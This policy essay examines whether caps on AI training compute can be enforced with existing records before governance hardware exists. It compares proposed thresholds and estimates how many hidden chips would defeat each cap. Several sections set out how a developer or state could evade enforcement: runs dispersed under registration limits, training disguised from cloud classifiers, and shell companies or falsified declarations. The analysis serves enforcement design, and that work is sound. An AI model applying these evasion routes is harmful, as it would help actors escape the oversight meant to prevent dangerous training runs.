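# Whether caps on AI training compute can be enforced before chips carry governance hardware

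## What a compute cap is, and when one binds

A compute cap prohibits training any AI model with more than a stated number of operations, whatever the model is for and whoever builds it. People who favour caps mostly expect very large training runs to produce systems that their makers could not control, and they see no reliable way to recognise such a system in advance. Enforcing a cap requires some way of knowing how much computation a developer has used. Many proposals would get this information from the chips themselves, but the chips now in use mostly cannot provide it. An interim cap, in force before suitable chips are widespread, has to rely on other evidence.

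### What a cap counts

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that processes a large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work consists of adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a run of 10^25 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^24.

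*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the amount of arithmetic that went into a model, from FLOP per second, the speed at which a machine can do arithmetic. A cap on training compute limits total FLOP, so an actor with slow equipment can still reach the limit by running it for longer.

The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training models or for inference (running a finished model). Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual unit for counting them. It performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so a single H100 running at full speed would need about thirty years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so analysts measure mixed collections in H100-equivalents, counting a chip three times as fast as an H100 as three.

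Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, and a government could in principle try to limit any of these. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for choosing compute. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity; 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, based on the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It is excludable, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but not the spread of an idea, and because very few firms can make the best chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count one firm that makes the necessary lithography machines, one that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and three that produce the high-bandwidth memory. It is also quantifiable, because two parties can write a number of operations into a contract. Al Ramiah and colleagues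 add that a limit on compute takes effect before a model exists, whereas tests on finished models catch only the dangers that the testers thought to look for.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce such abilities. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. If that rate holds, a training run at a fixed cap will, after three years, produce abilities that would have taken about 27 times as much compute when the cap was set. Whoever sets the cap must therefore keep lowering it to hold abilities constant.

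### Caps and reporting thresholds

Existing laws use compute figures to set reporting thresholds, above which a developer owes duties such as disclosure but may keep training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer may still finish the model and then train a much larger one. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud companies with very large clusters, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both the Act and the order relied on figures supplied by developers. US state laws impose similar duties.

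No government appears to have a compute cap in force as of early December 2026. The closest proposal in Washington is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as exceeding human cognitive ability. Enforcing that ban would mean judging abilities, which is much harder than counting operations. The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy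 Roundup*, still found the shape of any AI legislation unclear on 1 December.

The industry's own drafts are further from a cap. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a federal bill that would require the largest developers to test their models and publish safety plans. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government could not block a model because of the size of its training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went somewhat further in an outline of 30 November, which included safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible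 and undesirable".

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that people may mistake for a compute cap. It would cut the share of a company's computing that goes into research on new capabilities, from 66 percent to 20 percent in their example. The company could still train a model of any size if it took longer.

### The proposed caps and their numbers

Actual caps exist only in draft. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early one as a full treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would have states prohibit civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", and regulate developers from 10^21 FLOP upwards. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to come down. The draft's enforcement provisions are thin. States would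 report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware and promise to negotiate "in good faith" over access for independent evaluators. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so on a literal reading it would not count the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that developers now use for most large-scale training.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten record the ban level as 10^25 FLOP, which is probably reliable because Koopmanschap worked on both papers. The earlier paper is less definite. It mentions 10^25 as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and that would trigger closer scrutiny if crossed. It focuses on the controls themselves, including limits inside the chips, a global chip registry, export controls and production quotas.

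The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need neither. The draft would also ban post-training, the further work that developers do on a model after the main run, above 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, this limit would affect even quite small firms and university groups. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because the threefold yearly gain from such research would otherwise let developers train increasingly capable models under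 the cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals with numbers: *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both set the threshold for a ban far higher.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Other controls from |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP (regulation) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | none stated |
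| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, so they would restrict very different sets of models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A cap of 10^24 would forbid anyone to train either model again, while a cap of 10^25 would permit both. Evidence about the current frontier is rough because developers seldom publish their totals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 when he criticized a proposed 10^25 safety cutoff as too low, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI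 Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure comes from one side of a policy argument, but if it is about right, a cap of 10^27 would allow today's leading models and stop only their successors.

Proposals of this sort rely on up to three hardware functions. The first is location. A chip can answer a coded signal from a server whose position is known, and the delay of the answer limits how far away the chip can be. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits this method to Brass and Aarne. The second is on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations in a way that its owner cannot alter. The third is licensing, which makes a chip slow down or stop when its operating licence (a cryptographic permission that somebody else must renew) expires. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering, are also the least mature. The draft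 by Scher and colleagues does not wait for them and begins with human inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips.

### The test for a binding cap

A cap on training compute is binding if it changes what an actor does and symbolic if it doesn't, however severe its wording. Three tests determine whether a cap binds a particular actor, and it must pass all of them.

A compute cap binds an actor when it forbids something the actor would otherwise do. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP does not bind a university laboratory that could not afford a run a thousandth of that size, so the laboratory's compliance is no evidence of whether the cap can be enforced. Whether a cap binds depends as much on the date as on the number. In 2023, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped no run that any company could then carry out.

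Whether a cap binds depends partly on whether someone would notice a breach before it is complete. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, and evidence found a year later can support a punishment but cannot undo the training. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of other models, which takes far more intrusive measures. Miotti's draft addresses the same problem by obliging states to rehearse stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit.

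Whether a cap binds depends partly on whether the response to a breach would hurt the actor more than the breach would help it. Much of the technical literature does not cover this question. Koopmanschap and Barten say they end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. Miotti proposes that states report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and allow for escalation to measures that would disrupt a forbidden project.

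Detection and response can partly make up for each other. Suppose that an actor gains G from a completed breach and loses C if caught, and that p is the chance that somebody catches the run in time to stop it. The actor then expects to lose by breaking the cap when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × G. The penalty must exceed the gain if the chance of detection is one half, nine times the gain if it is one in ten, and a ninth of the gain if it is nine in ten. The formula assumes that the actor can put a figure on gains and losses and weighs them coolly. A government that expects the model to decide a war may not think any penalty large enough, and enforcing the cap against it depends almost entirely on finding the run and physically stopping it.

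American law sets a similar standard for agreements between companies and the committee that reviews foreign investment on security grounds. A former committee official notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that these agreements must by statute be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official applies this standard to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies endorsed internal controls and outside audits, and finds nothing in it that compels a signatory to do anything. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* likewise found no stated mechanism for holding a company liable. A compute cap written in the same language would be symbolic for all six companies.

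### Four kinds of actor

Whether a cap binds and can be enforced depends heavily on who is tempted to break it. A domestic developer is the easiest case because it has known premises, a payroll and bank accounts, and courts can reach its executives. The leading companies would almost certainly exceed a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP if they were free to, so a cap at that level would bind. The threat of prison would give their executives a strong reason to comply, even if breaking the cap would raise the share price.

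A cloud customer rents chips from a provider, which already records chip-hours for billing and can cut off service in the middle of a run. But the customer has few local assets to seize, and Ansari warns that it can split its work among several providers or jurisdictions, none of which sees the total.

A rival state that joins an agreement promises to obey the cap, but it controls the police, courts and military sites on its own territory and can order its companies to lie. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Ansari thinks it is unrealistic to demand tamper-proof hardware against an opponent with a state's laboratories. He would settle for hardware on which tampering leaves a visible trace, comparable to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. This helps only if other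 states are willing to act on evidence of tampering.

A state or group outside the agreement makes no declarations and admits no inspectors, and members can only deny it chips, put pressure on it or sabotage its work. Such actors may be well behind the leaders, but a cap gives them time to catch up by stopping the leaders from advancing. Scher and colleagues guessed in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause on anyone else, they guessed that the next closest actor would need perhaps a couple of years.

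## Working out how many hidden chips would defeat a cap

Secretly breaking a compute cap takes chips that the enforcers do not know about or do not watch. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many, which determines how thorough the enforcers have to be. A government can overlook many small collections of chips without much risk if a forbidden run takes 300,000 chips, but very little if the run takes 300.

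### Chips needed for a given cap

The formula is:

chips needed = cap ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that goes into useful training. In practice it is well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues describe 50 percent as realistic but optimistic, and the figures below are based on 40 percent.

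An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 at 40 percent utilisation does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 290 H100s. Reaching a cap ten times higher in the same time would take ten times as many chips, and halving the length of the run would double the number needed.

Defeating a cap takes fewer hidden chips if the chips are newer. According to Nvidia's specifications, a site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can do 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 4 × 10^15 per chip, and 7 × 10^20 when training at 8-bit precision, or 17.5 × 10^15 per chip. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts either the 16-bit equivalent of the work or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore uses up as much of the cap as a 16-bit one,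 and a developer who trains in 8-bit reaches the limit sooner on the same chips.

| Cap | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit | Rubins, 16-bit | Rubins, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 150 | 72 | 17 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,500 | 720 | 170 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 15,000 | 7,200 | 1,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 150,000 | 72,000 | 17,000 |

(All figures assume 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.)

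These numbers are for a single run that works the first time. A real project would also need spare chips and would spend computation on experiments and failed attempts.

The 100 days are an assumption too, and a cheat could train for longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting, which is one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to start later with better equipment and a bigger budget. At today's growth rates the limit is about four and a half months. The paper assumes that a strict treaty would slow growth to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, which would raise the limit to 740 days.

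In 740 days, 39 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP and 39,000 could do 10^27. The more a treaty slows the field, the longer a cheat can take to train a model, and the fewer chips it needs. But a two-year project gives informants and inspectors much more time to find it.

### What a hidden stock could train

The same formula shows what a hidden stock of a given size could do.

| Hidden stock | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in 740 days |
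|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

A thousand H100s would have cost about $30 million in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues give, which a mid-sized company could easily afford. In 100 days, those chips could do three times the computation allowed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP and could not reach 10^27 in any useful time.

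Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If each were equal to one H100, an actor could break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days with one chip in 70. The share is one in 700 for a cap of 10^26, one in 7,000 for 10^25, and one in 70,000 for 10^24. A lower cap therefore requires a more complete count of chips, and almost no national inventory of anything is as complete as a cap of 10^24 would require.

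Scher and colleagues similarly argue against monitoring only new chips, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and does not shrink as the total grows. The required completeness of monitoring will also change. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the cap were lowered to match, the number of hidden chips needed to defeat it would fall in proportion.

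### The size at which searching fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the sites that inspectors already know, steering new chips into those sites, and finding chips elsewhere. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the violation size below which the available methods stop working.

Controlling known sites and controlling where new chips go both work reasonably well even when small numbers of chips matter. Inspectors can cut the power to a whole site if they cannot tell what it is doing, and so few factories make advanced chips that governments could watch or even halt production. Finding hidden sites is the weak point, but if tracking new chips works, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

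They estimate that that search stops working below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The likely reason is that a site of 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres, whereas a site of 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Electricity records have a similar limit, because bitcoin mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power around the clock.

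In 100 days, 10,000 H100s do 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A satellite search could therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26 or 10^27, but a run that broke a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 could fit in a building too small for this method to find. Hidden sites could do more with the newest chips. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 Rubins, so 10 megawatts would power about 4,000. In 100 days, these could do 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.4 × 10^26 in 8-bit. A site at the edge of detection could exceed a cap of 10^26 if it used 8-bit arithmetic.

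Deliberate hiding makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also give a rough ceiling of about a million chips with no known owner, because Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and much of the rest is probably traceable. One actor with a million H100s could train a model of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than any proposed cap allows. This ceiling is very loose, since most of those chips probably belong to many small owners with nothing to hide.

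The figure of 10,000 is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it is based on one analysis of public imagery, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues guess that intelligence services could find sites of about the same size. Both estimates are for searches from outside the country. A government looking for chips on its own territory can also demand declarations and read sales records, so it may be able to find much smaller sites.

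### The limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set their limit on unmonitored chips at 16 H100-equivalents, far below that breaking point. By the formula, 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring starts, and about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

The drafters' own test leaves less margin. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, and finds that undeclared chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. The drafters accept that an owner of such chips could pass the lower threshold, but call reaching the higher one "somewhat impractical". Two years is almost exactly the 740 days that a cheat might be willing to take under a strict treaty, so on these assumptions the limit has no margin left.

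The draft's separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP is easier to break. A cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computation in about six months, or in 73 days on the drafters' assumptions, and would be too small to require registration.

Newer chips also make the limit ambiguous. The draft defines an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Rubin counts as slightly more than four H100s under the first definition and almost nine under the second, if Nvidia's 8-bit training figure qualifies. An owner could therefore keep three Rubins unmonitored under the first definition but only one under the second, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

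Another option is to lower the 16-chip limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility, but this would make the search even harder. Scher and colleagues expect sites of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites below 100 may be quite difficult. A lower limit would also start to affect ordinary buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, so a limit of 16 chips is about 48 gaming cards and a limit of eight is about 24. Few households own that many, but plenty of small businesses could, and no government keeps a register of gaming cards.

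### Training spread over many sites

The calculation so far assumes that all the chips are in one place. Developers have also found ways to train a single model at several sites. Each site trains its own copy and only occasionally combines its results with the others' over ordinary internet connections. The copies diverge between these exchanges, so combining them wastes some of the work. Such a run needs more chips than the formula gives, and the more sites it uses, the more extra chips it needs.

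*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates the loss with a simulator based on published experiments. Using only sites below the 16-chip limit, an evader would need less than $2 million of hardware to pass 10^24 FLOP, about $31 million to pass 10^25 and $3.8 billion to pass 10^26. At 10^25, the dispersed run costs about three times as much as the same run in one place. The resulting model is also worse, because small sites lack the memory to train one of the best size. At 10^26, the dispersed run would produce a model that an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 could match. Spreading a run is therefore cheap near the strictest proposed caps, but only a state or a very large company could afford it near 10^26.

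The upper estimates are uncertain because the simulator extrapolates far beyond the largest published run with this family of methods. That run, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below even a cap of 10^24. The trend toward larger models trained this way is clearer. Ansari cites startups that had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, and Covenant-72B has about 72 billion. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical argument against compute governance, since large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

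A cheat who can spread training across many small sites does not need a building large enough to show up in satellite images, so the breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents offers little protection. The total number of untracked chips matters more. Dispersal wastes compute, so a dispersed run needs more chips than a concentrated one and leaves a larger gap in any good register, which helps enforcers.

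The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already prohibits unmonitored networks of this kind. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI acknowledges that the prohibition was hard to enforce as written, because the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI proposes adding a memory limit, so that any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register even if its chips were slow. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the evader to use five times as many sites.

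MIRI would rely mostly on people and records to detect a secret network. When the agreement starts, governments would locate and track a very large share of existing chips, leaving few for such a network. A frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of sites, each set up and maintained by technicians. With rewards and legal protection on offer, at least one technician would probably report the network. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, and evidence at one site might expose the others. MIRI concludes that the network would be very unlikely to stay secret.

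That conclusion is convincing for a frontier-scale run but much less convincing for a small one. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and technicians, so fewer people could report it. The draft's own cap is therefore the hardest to enforce this way, and enforcing it depends almost entirely on how complete the first count of chips is. Technical surveillance is unlikely to fill the gap. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers but doubts this would catch a competent evader, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates traffic monitoring as probably ineffective. It recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work instead.

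### What a count of pre-training leaves out

All of these figures describe pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, but running the model to make these attempts is inference. The draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", so a developer could argue that the attempts do not count. Two inspectors could then reach very different totals for the same project.

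The drafters set a lower limit for post-training because so many powerful models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Someone who starts from one of these models doesn't need a forbidden pre-training run. By the formula, 29 H100s can reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of the number needed to break the main cap. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are also easier to spread over several sites than pre-training.

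A cap on training compute does not cover inference. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, as current "reasoning" models do. Barnett suggests this would be less of a problem if dangerous abilities required an enormous amount of inference, because only large clusters could supply it, and the cap's enforcers would already be monitoring those.

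He is more worried about models that can do AI research, because they could find better training methods through inference alone, and the next forbidden run would then need fewer chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously speed up AI research enough for their inference to matter. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring inference would become harder as capabilities advanced.

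## Enforcing a cap from declarations and records

A government that set a compute cap tomorrow would at first have to enforce it using the declarations, sales and customs records, cloud accounts and electricity bills that companies and governments already keep for other reasons. These records help most when two parties with different interests have recorded the same chips or the same hours of work, because if one of them lies, their records won't match.

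| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What would expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute declaration | Developer | FLOP used in a run, by the developer's own count | Cluster logs, cloud bills, staff |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Chip-hours and the customer's stated identity | Payments, company registers, other providers' accounts |
| Sales record | Chip designer or server maker | The first buyer | A count of chips at the buyer's site |
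| Customs record | Exporting and importing states | Value and stated destination of a shipment | The other country's entry for the same trade |
| Electricity record | Utility or site operator | The most computation a site could have done | Grid data, or cooling equipment visible from outside |

### Developers' own figures

Only the developer has a direct record of the compute that went into a model. Its engineers can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or by counting the operations needed to train a model of that size on that amount of data. An auditor with both sets of figures could catch a crude falsification by comparing them, but would have more trouble finding a run that the developer left out.

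The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working system of compute declarations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and must keep documentation that includes the compute used. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that documentation, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can question a figure it doubts, but nobody routinely recalculates the figures developers submit. Evaluating a finished model reveals much more about its abilities than about the compute used to train it.

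Before its revocation, Executive Order 14110 also required reports on computing clusters above a threshold, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking. A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s and could do 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the threshold was far too high for enforcing any of the stricter proposed caps. Ansari credits the order with showing that governments can run such a reporting system, but adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies had a reason to lie.

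State laws work in much the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both focus on safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and neither appears to require a state agency to check the compute figure that triggers these duties. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could cover the compute figure if the auditors can see cluster logs as well as policies.

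Ansari found no independent technical means of checking compute figures in the EU, the United States or Britain, where the government evaluates models by voluntary agreement. None of the three could reliably tell whether a developer had left out a run, or had stayed under a threshold by spreading its training across reporting boundaries. Past compliance is a poor guide to how honest declarations would be under a cap, because a cap would give developers a much stronger reason to understate their compute.

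The best check on a false declaration is probably the developer's own staff. The engineers who plan a run know roughly how large it is, and so do many of the people who schedule the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends legal protection, anonymous reporting channels and cash rewards for insiders, modelled on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. After three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle in 2016, and the Commission awarded them $83 million in 2018.

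A developer can make whistleblowing less likely by keeping the project small and secret, or by dividing the work so that few employees know the total compute used. A determined employer or state can also stop staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, which would let a nervous informant speak without seeking anyone out. California law already protects some employees who report serious dangers from AI models. A cap would need wider protection, because an employee may know that a run exceeded the cap without having evidence that the model is dangerous.

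### Cloud accounts

Cloud providers hold better records than almost anyone else. They already log chip type, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and data traffic for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates this monitoring as deployable now, although it doesn't cover a company's own data centers.

A limit on training compute converts easily into chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. But a provider does not know how efficiently a customer uses the chips, so to catch every such run it would have to assume full speed and flag customers at 280,000 hours. A customer renting 1,000 H100s would reach that in 12 days, and the provider would have to question many customers doing lawful work. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the provider would flag customers at 28 million hours, which few would reach. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim,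 in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Such a tally is only useful if the provider knows who the customer is. Customer identity rules, which Ansari compares to those for banks, would require providers to record a customer's real owners, key personnel and purpose. One provider can do this fairly easily, but someone would have to combine different providers' records to catch a customer who splits its work among them under different names.

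Providers could also try to recognise training from how the machines behave. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of records from an MIT computing center, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. They used signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip's cores and memory were, so a provider could run them without reading anyone's code.

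That result does not carry over to customers who disguise their work, because the classifiers were trained on users who had no reason to do so. A developer breaking a cap could add pointless calculations, pause at irregular intervals or run other jobs on the same machines, and would probably accept some loss of speed to stay hidden. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against such evasion, and that accuracy already falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

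Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms, because disguised training runs would be rare. Suppose customers describe 10,000 jobs as something other than AI training, ten of these are really training runs, and the classifier is right about 95 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the disguised runs and about 500 innocent jobs. A provider could still use the flags to decide which accounts to examine first, but a flag alone would justify very little. The classifier also cannot distinguish a lawful training run from a forbidden one. Making that distinction requires the tally of chip-hours.

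### Sales, customs and electricity records

Sales records give a good estimate of how many chips exist. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's quarterly revenue among chip models and applying estimated prices. It then checks the result against Nvidia's disclosure that, by October 2025, it had shipped 4 million chips of the generation that includes the H100 and 3 million of the next one. A 1 percent error in that total of 7 million would be 70,000 chips, more than twice what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs to finish in 100 days. Nvidia's internal records are certainly more exact than an outsider's estimate, but a seller usually knows only who first bought the chips.

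Customs records can show what happened next, because two countries record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an example from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries sometimes classify the same goods differently, so a mismatch justifies an investigation but does not prove a crime. This gap was visible partly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so importers had little reason to lie. A state secretly breaking a cap could falsify its import figures, and investigators would then need an honest record from the exporting country.

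Wasil and colleagues add that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. Buyers can avoid this by using shell companies, and can avoid customs analysis by using older or domestically made chips.

Electricity records put a ceiling on what a site could have computed. At about one kilowatt per H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses roughly 700 megawatt-hours, which a 10-megawatt site uses in three days. The records may therefore expose a company that declares too few chips, but they will not expose one that declares the right number and misdescribes what they were doing. Ansari warns that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

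Power use and imports are more informative together. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site imports 10,000 H100s and then draws only 5 megawatts, half the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

### How well records kept chips out of China

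American export controls are the best available test of tracking chips through records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives exporters a legal duty to know where the chips are going and smugglers a reason to falsify records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, these would have made up about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year.

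Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI compute was diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales the result up for undetected diversions, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year and adds an allowance for buyers who didn't use dealers, giving about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI compute.

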